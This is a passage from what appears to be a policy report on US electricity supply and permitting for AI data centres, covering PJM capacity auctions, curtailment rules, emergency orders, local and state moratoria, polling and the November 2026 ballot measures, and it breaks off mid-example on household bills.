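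It's less clear that a higher price would have fixed the shortage. At eleven times the 2024/25 price, the July auction attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades. PJM's board had noted in January that many developers with signed connection agreements weren't starting construction, despite record prices. It partly blamed the auction's one-year commitments, which give lenders little assurance about a plant that will run for decades. PJM also designed the auctions to be held three years before the delivery year, but the December 2025 auction came only 18 months before, too late to build most new plants in time.

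AI companies wouldn't cut their demand much either. At the price cap, capacity for a 1 GW site costs about $119 million a year, or 1.4% of the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion in Epoch AI's model.

Much of the shortfall is only forecast, because PJM has to buy capacity for data centres that nobody has built yet. PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that checks the auctions for fairness, calculated that this forecast demand added $29.4 billion to capacity costs over four auctions. The firm warned that the next auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion, according to Phillips in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*.

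PJM's next capacity auction is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026 and covers June 2029 to May 2030. On 27 November, consumer advocates from five states asked FERC to postpone it until PJM removes data centres from the forecast or FERC rules on their complaint. They want an answer by 8 December. PJM's board had already refused a delay, saying that buying less capacity would hurt reliability and that the price cap protects customers. The cap limits how much an inflated forecast can cost customers, but they can still pay the full capped price for capacity that proves unnecessary.

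### Connect and manage

PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (16 January 2026) offered new sites of 50 MW or more a choice. A data centre could bring new generation to match its demand and get a faster connection for that generation, or it could connect without new supply but have to cut its use first when the grid ran short. Under the second option, which PJM called "connect and manage", the site could switch to its backup generators or shut down. The board expected such cuts to be rare and only for a limited number of hours.

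Unusually, new data centres would cut back before PJM called on its demand response customers, whom it pays to be available to reduce their use when power is short. The board argued that data centres would otherwise trigger demand response so often that those customers might leave the programme. It also kept the new sites in the capacity market, so they would pay for capacity like everyone else even though they would lose power first. It reasoned that supply was so tight that removing them probably wouldn't lower the price, and other customers would have to pay their share.

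PJM could have gone further and refused to connect sites it couldn't supply. The market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM had the authority to refuse, and FERC denied the complaint in March. RTO Insider reports that FERC called the issues very important but found no proof that PJM would break the law or its own rules without that authority. PJM's own board didn't want to limit connections.

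Connect and manage had a legal weak point because the states, not FERC, regulate retail sales. A data centre that buys from its local utility is a retail customer, even if it uses as much power as a city. The board acknowledged in January that PJM couldn't order an individual retail customer to cut its use.

By June, PJM's staff had replaced compulsory cuts with a public registry of large sites, partly to avoid a long court fight. In an emergency, PJM would set how many megawatts each local zone had to drop, and the local utility would make the cuts within ten minutes, following any priorities its state had set. A utility ordered to drop 500 MW could take all of it from one large campus or black out well over a hundred thousand homes. Staff warned that without state rules, residential customers might bear a disproportionate share of the cuts.

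The board nevertheless included curtailment in the package it announced in late July. The August filing proposed an Interim Resource Adequacy Service, under which a large site without matching new supply could connect if it agreed to curtailment in the lead-up to an emergency. FERC rejected this on 9 October, along with the proposed rules for data centres that bring their own capacity. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, FERC found that the plan placed obligations directly on retail customers and dictated which of them would lose power. FERC also thought the plan appeared to set a retail rate through its compensation scheme and to discriminate against large users.

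The registry remains, so utilities have to report each large site's location, its capacity supply and its schedule for increasing power use. PJM will therefore know where the large users are, but it can't cut their power before other customers'.

That decision now rests with the states. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and urged state regulators to write clear rules, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. But he would use up voluntary demand response first, the reverse of the board's order. States also have reason to hesitate, because one that cuts off its data centres first may lose the next one to a neighbour on the same grid, while a shortage of power plants affects the whole region.

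PJM's November filing instead relies on the voluntary services described in the previous section, whose customers agree to cuts. This may be easier to defend than compulsory cuts for a whole class of retail customers, though FERC has yet to rule on the filing.

### A one-time purchase of new supply

PJM also wants to buy new supply outside its regular auction. Explaining the Grid's *ANATOMY OF A DELAY* (2026) recounts that in January the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states agreed that PJM should hold a special auction by September. PJM filed its plan for this Reliability Backstop Procurement on 31 July. Under the plan, PJM would buy up to 6,831 MW, the full July shortfall.

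The contracts would last up to 15 years, which addresses the lenders' worry about one-year commitments. Each winning supplier would receive the price it bid, and the average across all winners couldn't exceed $555 per megawatt per day, almost exactly the price in PJM's simulation of the July auction without a cap. The regular auction would keep paying existing plants the capped price, so customers would pay the higher price only for new supply.

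On 29 September FERC accepted the basic design but suspended it for five months, until 28 February 2027. National Law Review (2026) explains that it was still undecided who would pay, how much collateral electricity suppliers must post, and what a utility would owe if it left PJM. FERC's main concern was that PJM's measure of growth might miss data centres already in its baseline forecast, leaving other customers to pay for them.

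PJM filed a revised version on 29 October. It would divide the cost among zones according to how much large loads grow between the actual 2026 summer peak and the 2028/29 forecast. Bidding would run from 1 to 28 March 2027, with results on 10 May (PJM, 2026). If everything cleared at the maximum price, the purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Data centres could easily afford this, since a 1 GW site's share would be about $203 million a year, or 2.4% of its yearly cost in Epoch AI's model.

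Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM might need to buy much less, as little as 630 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large users (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM plans to recalculate the target in April. A figure near 630 MW would suggest the consumer advocates were largely right, because most of July's shortfall would have come from data centres that were never going to open in time.

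The backstop also can't help soon, because suppliers have until June 2032 to start running, four years after the start of the delivery year with the shortfall. For whatever part of the shortage is real, PJM will have to rely on mild weather, demand response and, in the worst hours, cutting customers off.

### The emergency orders of 2026

In an emergency, PJM can already move data centres onto their backup generators if the US Energy Secretary allows it. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary order power plants and other equipment to run when electricity is short. PJM asked for this permission on 17 May 2026, when temperatures were heading into the nineties Fahrenheit and many plants were closed for spring maintenance. It expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the next day's peak.

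The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) granted the request on 18 May and expired at the end of 20 May. It covered backup generators and batteries at data centres and other large industrial and commercial sites. PJM could use them only as a last resort, just before or during the highest of three emergency alert levels, when utilities start cutting off ordinary customers. Hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment works and similar sites were exempt.

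PJM had asked that utilities be able to disconnect a data centre from the grid so that its backup supply would take over automatically. If the generators start properly, the site keeps computing and the grid has more power for everyone else, so the order was not permission to turn off AI chips. The order would not have covered a site without backup generation.

PJM doesn't appear to have used this authority in May. Its review of the heatwave (PJM, 2026) lists an alert at the lowest of the three levels, along with calls for demand response from customers who had agreed to cut their use in return for payment. The calls covered about 710 MW around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia and another 110 MW in Columbus, Ohio.

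The Department of Energy issued PJM similar orders in January, on 30 June, in mid-July and in October. The mid-July order also gave generating plants relief from emissions limits, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory. In Florida, backup generation actually ran during a cold spell in February, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

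Repeated emergency orders are a poor substitute for a rule, because each lasts only days and data centre owners can't plan around an order that may arrive the night before. But the orders show that the federal government is willing to have power cut to data centres before households, at least when the data centres have their own generators.

### Texas's cut-off law

Texas avoids PJM's legal problem because the state oversees both ERCOT and the local utilities. Under Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), a 2025 state law, any power user of 75 MW or more that connects after the end of 2025 must install equipment that lets its utility disconnect it during a load shed. A load shed is a controlled blackout, in which utilities cut off some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

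The law also lets ERCOT tell large sites with substantial backup generation to run their generators or use less grid power, once ERCOT has used up the emergency services it buys in the market. A separate programme pays large users who volunteer to cut back before an expected emergency. Compulsory cuts therefore come late in the sequence in Texas, whereas PJM's board wanted them before demand response.

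The disconnection rule exempts every site connected before 2026, and the governor's audit has kept most new large sites from starting up since August, so the rule probably still covers few running data centres. It will matter more if the Batch Zero projects get built, since nearly all of them will be new and large enough to be covered.

### How flexible a data centre can be

The case for cutting data centres first rests on how rarely grids are full. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University, 2025) added a constant new load to hourly demand in the 22 largest US grid-balancing areas, which cover about 95% of the country's peak, and cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded the area's historical peak. The existing system could take 76 GW of new load if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%, and 126 GW if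 they gave up 1%.

These are upper estimates. The study left out transmission limits and spread the new load across the whole country, though builders cluster in places such as northern Virginia. It also assumed that the system can comfortably meet existing peak demand. PJM no longer has the reserves it wants for that, so its flexible users would have to cut back more often than in the national estimates.

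Engineers have also shown that an AI cluster can cut its power use without shutting down. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the start-up Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours when demand was high. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and kept urgent ones within agreed performance limits. But the cluster was tiny by current standards, and a 25% reduction is much easier than the complete disconnection a utility may need in an emergency.

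Operators who need constant service have several objections. Many promise customers that servers will be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Fifty hours without power would be more than 500 times that. Companies that rent out space often don't control their tenants' servers, so they can't slow the work down and can only cut the power. Diesel backup generators are noisy and dirty, and air permits usually limit how long they may run.

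The Data Center Coalition attacked an early compulsory version of PJM's plan in 2025 as discriminatory, and FERC partly agreed in its October ruling. A data centre that pays the full price for capacity can reasonably complain if it gets worse service. PJM responds that the new sites are causing the shortage and can avoid the cuts by bringing their own supply. That response is weaker for small operators that can't finance a power plant, so the rule would favour the largest AI companies.

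### What curtailment costs in compute

A data centre that shuts down for 50 hours a year loses about 0.6% of its running time. One that waits two years for a firm connection loses all 17,520 hours, as much as it would lose in 350 years of such shutdowns. Even at 500 hours a year, the shutdowns would take 35 years to equal the wait, and the chips will be obsolete long before then.

Sites lose somewhat more computing time than the hours without power, because training runs have to be saved and reloaded. If the 50 hours come as 25 two-hour shutdowns, and saving and reloading takes another half hour each time, the site loses 62.5 hours, or 0.7% of the year. For inference, the timing matters more than the total, because cuts are most likely on hot weekday afternoons, when many customers are at work. A company has to turn those customers away unless it has spare servers in another region to handle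 their requests. A site with working backup generators loses no compute and pays only for fuel.

Cutting off data centres when power runs short also has little effect on the total supply of compute. If the 30 GW of new data centres that PJM expects by 2030 all shut down for 50 hours a year, the loss averaged over the year would be about 170 MW, roughly the demand of one medium-sized campus. Delaying all 30 GW by a year would lose 175 times as much running time.

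Curtailment is a mild form of rationing for AI, and a clear rule for it could increase the supply of compute. If a state commission can cut off a data centre on the afternoons when power is shortest, it has less reason to make the data centre wait for a new power plant. Without such a rule, the commission has to weigh each new connection against the risk of blackouts in people's homes, and refusing is the safer choice for officials who answer to voters.

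## Building permits and data centre moratoria

A developer who has secured power for a data centre still needs permission to build it, and the officials who grant permission often answer to the people who will live next door. In 2025 and 2026, hundreds of American towns and counties imposed moratoria, which temporarily stopped data centre approvals. In July 2026, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for the largest sites.

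### Who can refuse what

A large data centre typically needs the approvals below, though the details differ by state.

| Approval | What it covers | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | Use of the land, noise, height, distance from homes | City, county or township |
| Building permit | Construction standards | City or county |
| Air permit | Exhaust from backup generators and on-site gas plants | Usually the state environmental agency |
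| Water, wetland and stormwater permits | Water use, discharges, run-off, damage to wetlands | Usually the state agency; federal officials for some wetlands |
| Water and sewer service | Room in the mains and treatment works | Local utility |
| Power plant siting | Location of a large on-site plant | A state board, in some states |

Zoning gives local governments the most room to refuse a data centre. If the local code allows data centres "by right", staff must approve any plan that meets the written standards. If the land needs rezoning or a special exception, elected officials usually vote on it after hearing neighbours' objections. Many codes were written before anyone proposed a 100 MW computing site and don't mention data centres. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a legal researcher's survey of local moratoria, found that this gap was the most commonly cited reason for a moratorium.

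State permits depend more on technical standards, so refusals are harder to justify. But an agency can hold up a project just as effectively if it stops processing applications.

A single missing approval can hold up a data centre, even if it has all the others. Most of OpenAI's Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico is under construction, but the air permit for its gas plants is still pending, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised an executive order on data centres on her first day in office. If the state refuses the permit, OpenAI will have to find another way to power the campus.

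Developers sometimes withdraw before officials reject their projects. Howell Township, Michigan, adopted a six-month moratorium after a developer proposed a $1 billion campus backed by Meta, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request. In Prosper, Texas, a developer withdrew hours before the town council was due to discuss its project, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

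The Carnegie Endowment estimates that delay costs a 100 MW site $550 million a year, so a six-month pause on permits would cost about $275 million if the permit is what holds the site up. The pause may cost the developer very little if the site faces a longer wait for the grid anyway. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) reported that a 300 MW project in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was already on hold in June because of a backlog at New York's grid operator.

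### Pauses, bans, thresholds and conditions

Most local limits are temporary. A council stops accepting or approving applications while its staff write rules, and the median pause in Bommarito's survey lasts a year. Some pauses end early, as in Mason, Michigan, which lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, once it had created a new zoning district for data centres. Others are extended. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day pause in July 2025 and has extended it several times.

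A pause can also turn into a ban. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then permanently banned those above 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. A single building on a large AI campus may cover 250,000 square feet, so Groton's limit excludes such campuses. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres of any size.

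Some moratoria exempt smaller sites by setting a power threshold. Oklahoma City's applies only above 75 MW, while neighbouring Edmond's covers every data centre, according to KGOU's *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* (2026). A high threshold mainly affects AI training, while a low one also covers organisations that few protesters had in mind. AEI's *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* objects that a 1 MW limit proposed in Virginia would cover university research centres, regional telecom companies and government agencies.

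Other authorities let developers build on certain conditions. Pennsylvania now requires them to fund their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and obtain local consent before the state issues permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Michigan legislators have proposed blocking site plans and utility connections until the operator signs an agreement on matters such as local hiring and water use. A company with enough money can meet conditions like these and start building, whereas during a moratorium it has to wait like everyone else.

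### Counting the local pauses

Bommarito used AI research agents to collect about 4,400 documents from all 50 states, including ordinances, board minutes and news articles. After removing duplicates and extensions of the same measure, he counted 222 moratoria in 30 states as of April 2026. About 207 mention data centres, and the rest cover only other projects, such as solar farms, battery storage or cryptocurrency mining. Ohio had 35, Michigan 34 and Georgia 24.

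Of the measures with a recorded date, 59 were from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026, so the monthly average rose from about five to more than thirty. Nearly all of Michigan's measures came within six months, after developers had proposed at least 16 sites in ten counties.

The accompanying dataset, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), lists 148 of the 222 pauses as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as expired or as replaced or rescinded by local governments.

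Other counts vary widely. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* found at least 20 proposals at all levels of government since 2025. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counted at least 100 localities with an approved pause in late July, and McGuireWoods gave a similar figure in August for bans and restrictions together. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gives the highest count.

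These figures conflict less than they seem to. The low figures are minimums, and Brookings' figure was already out of date when it was published, since Bommarito had found 148 pauses in force three months earlier. The high figure includes permanent bans and is probably a running total. At the rate of early 2026, Bommarito's list would have passed 300 adopted measures by mid-July. If a quarter of those had ended, as in his April data, about 225 would still be in force.

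The number of moratoria is a poor measure of how much construction they prevent. When Edmond extended its moratorium in November, a council member said that no data centre developer had approached the city. Coweta County, Georgia, whose moratorium counts equally in the total, faced a proposal for a campus costing about $17 billion.

### New York's executive order

On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to pause permits for data centres above 20 MW for one year. An earlier version would have paused them for three years. The bill also required utilities to put large data centres in their own customer class and provided for benefits to host communities.

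Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own narrower order, Executive Order No. 62, on 14 July. It directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand any data centre that can draw 50 MW or more. The affected permits include certain air, water, wetland and stormwater permits. Applications the department had declared complete before 14 July can go ahead.

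The pause ends when another state department finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said the study will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. If the study runs late, the pause gets longer without a vote to extend it.

The order still allows towns to issue their own approvals. Davis Polk (2026) advises that projects needing only routine state sign-offs, such as coverage under an existing general permit, still have "a clear path forward". That may help a site with little effect on water or wetlands, but large AI campuses usually have many backup generators. One proposal near Massena, in the north of the state, would draw 635 MW and have 316 diesel generators, so it would be hard to build on routine approvals alone.

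Unlike the grid queues, the order takes account of what the computing is for. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including Empire AI, a research consortium, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. A university cluster can therefore get its permits while a commercial AI developer with the same equipment waits.

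New York's executive order pausing data centre permits cites nearly 12 GW of data centre requests in the state's grid queue in May, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Judging by Texas, where the grid operator excluded three-fifths of the power in its queue, much of that capacity would never have been built anyway.

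As of 23 November, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the legislature's stricter version, and she has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Signing it would lower the threshold to 20 MW and put the pause into law, whereas a governor can withdraw an executive order at any time.

### Maine's veto and the September announcements

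In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium on data centres. It would have covered those above 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. She said she supported a temporary pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project with strong local support at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

A single project therefore decided the outcome for the whole state. Hochul could write her own exemptions, but Mills had to accept or reject the legislature's bill as written. Her objection also shows a drawback of statewide pauses, which stop projects even in towns that want them.

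By June, 14 states had considered a moratorium, but only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed one. Arif Gasilov, an energy consultant quoted in ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future*, said the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon all announced "pauses or refusals" within one week in September. These announcements do not amount to statewide moratoria.

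Oregon's pause covers only state property. On 8 September, Governor Tina Kotek told agencies to stop work on unapproved requests to buy, lease or cross state land for data centres, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. The pause lasts until July 2027 unless the state acts sooner. It could delay a power line or pipe that crosses state land, but a developer with a private site and private access can carry on. Local officials in Eastern Oregon, where Amazon has built many data centres, expected little effect, according to OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026).

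In July, Oregon Governor Kotek had also cancelled the sale of 32 acres of state land in Salem to developers planning a $5 billion data centre, though it was unclear whether she could stop the project (Dake, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center*). The evidence for New Hampshire and Connecticut is much thinner, because Gasilov doesn't explain which governor announced a pause and which refused something, or what either decision covered.

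### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on 24 June. The bills would stop data centre construction nationwide. According to Brookings, they cover sites with a peak load above 20 MW that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, and facilities used to develop or run AI models at scale.

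The bill's moratorium would end when Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Brookings quotes a similar condition, that the law must ensure "the safety and prosperity of the American people". AI companies that wanted to build again would therefore have a reason to help pass safety legislation. Local pauses, by contrast, usually end when officials have written rules about noise, water or land.

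The moratorium would be a blunt safety measure in the meantime. Companies could continue to train more capable models in the data centres they already have. Their progress would depend partly on whether they could upgrade those sites, which the bill also restricts, according to AI Now. Computing power there would keep growing if owners could replace old chips with better ones, and would level off if they couldn't.

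The bill had made little progress by late July, partly because members of both parties feared falling behind China. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had nevertheless called for a national moratorium. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. They would also need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and his administration wants AI infrastructure built faster.

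### Whether a pause helps

AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, supports state and national pauses on data centre construction as well as local ones, arguing that a town acting alone may just push a project next door. When Elon Musk's company xAI met resistance to a project in Memphis, it moved the project across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected the same people's air and water. A utility can also pass a data centre's electricity costs on to customers in towns that never agreed to host one. AI Now wants local pauses to last at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part.

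The Brookings paper is less opposed to pauses than its title suggests. It accepts that they can give a community time to negotiate, but argues that they don't slow projects already under way and may only quiet the opposition for a while. Unless officials use the time to collect data and consult residents, the same dispute resumes when the pause ends. The paper objects more strongly to long-term bans, which it says could harm the digital economy if legislators draft them too broadly.

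Supporters can argue that a small planning office needs a pause to do the work Brookings wants. A pause may also help officials get information, since companies keep much of the data about their sites private and have more reason to share it when they can't build. In Bommarito's sample of 348 texts, 64% state an intention to study the issue, though that doesn't prove the study happens. Only about a fifth contain the detailed findings that courts look for. Mason's five weeks and DeKalb County's repeated extensions suggest that a lot depends on whether staff have started drafting.

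The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has calculated that a one-year moratorium in one state would delay AI progress by only hours, according to a technology executive quoted by ITPro, partly because developers rebuild blocked sites elsewhere. If so, opponents of state pauses have little reason to fear for AI progress, but AI Now is also right that the burden moves to somebody else. The relocation argument doesn't apply to a national moratorium, under which a blocked project would have to go abroad.

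### Approved projects, lawsuits and override laws

Under the vested rights doctrine, a developer who has obtained a valid permit and spent money relying on it may be able to finish the project under the old rules. ECO TIP West is using this argument against Chatham County, North Carolina. The company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data centre after the county confirmed that zoning allowed the project by right.

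This protection gives developers a reason to hurry. The moratorium that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised in Texas would start on 19 January. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) notes that some developers now have reason to seek stormwater permits before they need them, so that they can start clearing land. As with the grid queue, the threat of a limit prompts applications that might otherwise have come later or not at all.

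Other developers challenge the moratorium itself, often by arguing that the local government had no power to adopt one. After Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, a developer sued for $100 million, claiming that Texas counties generally lack zoning authority. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. Such lawsuits can make a county back down before a court rules, since few rural budgets could cover damages on that scale.

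Even where local governments have the power to pause data centre development, a carelessly adopted moratorium may fail in court. California allows emergency moratoria only against a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and a developer argues that Imperial County's rests only on local opposition. Some states require an ordinance rather than a resolution. Courts also expect governments to carry out the study they promised, and Bommarito warns that a moratorium becomes harder to defend after 12 to 18 months without progress on it. In his sample, 59% of the texts don't define what they are pausing and 77% contain no exemptions, which suggests that many are open to challenge.

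Permanent bans are riskier still. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says an absolute ban would "almost certainly be doomed to failure" as an illegal exclusion of a lawful land use. That is a confident prediction, given that the same article says there are few court decisions in this field so far.

Some states have taken the choice away from local governments. A 2025 West Virginia law bars counties and municipalities from limiting data centres "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Bommarito found no other state that had specifically barred data centre moratoria by April 2026, although Virginia and Pennsylvania don't allow local moratoria of any kind. States have overridden local limits on solar farms much more often, so they have a model to copy if they want to do the same for data centres.

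Officials who can't impose a moratorium may still have other ways to block data centres. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, concluded that it couldn't lawfully impose a blanket pause. Instead, it stopped allowing data centres by right, so each new one now needs a special exception. Pennsylvania's new local consent requirement likewise lets a municipality reject individual projects, though it can't pause them all. A law like West Virginia's restricts only local governments, so a future governor who wanted fewer data centres could still try to delay the state's own air and water permits.

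## Why the public objects, and how the votes have gone

Most voters agree with the officials who pause or refuse data centres. Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, asked registered voters the same question about a new data centre near where they live four times in twelve months, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In August 2025, 43% supported one and 42% opposed it. A year later, 75% were opposed.

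### What the polls asked

In Heatmap's August 2026 poll of 2,045 registered voters, 61% were strongly opposed. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 percentage points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans.

Gallup asked whether people favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area", specifying that it was "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed and 27% in favour. Strong opposition ranged from 39% of Republicans to 56% of Democrats. Gallup surveyed 1,000 randomly selected adults in March, according to *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (AI Nexus Daily, 2026). In the same survey, fewer people (53%) opposed a local nuclear power plant.

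Other polls find less opposition, partly because of the answers they allow. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, found 61% opposed, 14% in support and a quarter neutral. One June poll found slightly more support than opposition, 38% to 34%, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The polls agree more closely that opposition is growing. Annenberg's figure for opposition rose 12 points in about four months, and Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that local support fell by half between March 2025 and April 2026.

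In the poll that Axios reported, only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home, so most aren't reacting to one they know. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) found that people who live near a data centre have much the same opinion of data centres as people who don't, so living near one seems neither to reassure people nor to make them angrier.

Opposing a nearby data centre is also different from opposing AI. In the Annenberg survey, local opposition jumped while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at about 40%. People who never used AI were almost twice as likely as heavy users to expect harm, but the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 64% and 60%. In an October poll for CNBC, nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress wrote rules,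 but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of home, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

### The ballot record

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits or new requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives.

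The measures differed a lot in strength. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) lists five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoria and two measures that only expressed opposition. Others added zoning requirements or gave voters a say on large projects. The Ohio results below come from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Ottawa's from O'Shea Becker's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*, and Alhambra's from Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

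| Place | Measure | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Alhambra, California | Ban on new data centres | 82% |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban above 25 MW | 80% |
| Urbana, Ohio | Ban above 7.5 MW | 77% |
| Ottawa, Kansas | Ten-year ban above 25 MW | 72% |
| Grove City, Ohio | City-wide vote on any project above set limits for land, power or water | 55% |
| Perry, Ohio | Developers who want tax breaks must post a bond behind their promises on jobs and tax | 87% |
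| Harwood, North Dakota | Independent review and a public hearing for large projects | 24% |

Seven Ohio cities set their limit at 25 MW, and campaigners seem to have copied the number from one another. Susan Beehler, who organised a petition in Mandan, North Dakota, said her group looked for petitions elsewhere that stood "without a big legal challenge", according to Prairie Public's *Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use* (2026). National Law Review notes that critics see no clear technical basis for the threshold, which may be lower than the one utilities use for large loads.

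At Epoch AI's typical cost, a 25 MW data centre would take about $1.1 billion to build, and it could run inference for a great many users. But the largest AI site is about 40 times that size, so the cap rules out the campuses that developers want for frontier training. Jessica Christopher, who wrote the Ottawa measure, suggested putting 25 MW in each of several neighbouring towns. Matching the New Carlisle site this way would take more than 40 towns.

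Some voters also removed the officials responsible. Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, after they approved a Meta project, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Urbana recalled its mayor with 73% of the vote. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned. The recalls may therefore matter more than the bans in the short run, because they show officials elsewhere who have yet to vote on a project that approving it could lead to their removal.

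In Harwood, the one exception, 325 people voted against the extra review and 105 for it. The town has roughly 800 residents, and the measure wouldn't have affected the large Applied Digital data centre already under construction there. A councilman feared that the measure might lead the company to remove its site from the town's boundaries, which would cost the town tax revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* (2026). The mayor said the measure would also have burdened other businesses. The result is therefore little evidence of enthusiasm for data centres.

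The industry won more clearly in Clarksville, Arkansas, on 1 December. About 65% of roughly 1,006 voters agreed to let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion project by the developer Serverfarm and cut the project's property tax by 65% for 30 years, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Serverfarm, not the city, has to repay the bonds, and construction had begun months before the vote.

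Two more towns vote this month, as McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium for data centres of 2,500 square feet or more, a threshold about the size of a large house. Mandan votes on 15 December on a 25 MW cap, prompted by a plan from the developer Stark Power. Coweta County, Georgia, votes on 12 January on a proposal to ban data centres and reverse the rezoning for the Project Sail campus, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election* (2026).

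Limits on data centres have won nearly every vote partly because of where the votes were held. Most of these places are small, and campaigners chose where to seek a vote, usually after a developer had proposed something nearby. In Ashville, Ohio, about 142 signatures were enough to force a referendum, according to Scioto Post. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) shows that campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected 2,800 signatures but needed 5,000, so Joplin isn't in the voting record. National polls don't have this selection bias, and they also find large majorities against local data centres. In a random set of towns, the industry would probably have won more often, but still less than half the time.

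### Household electricity bills

A data centre can push other customers' bills up or down. Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on power lines and other fixed costs, and its customers use 5,000 gigawatt-hours a year, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. Then a data centre of about 115 MW opens and uses another 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year.

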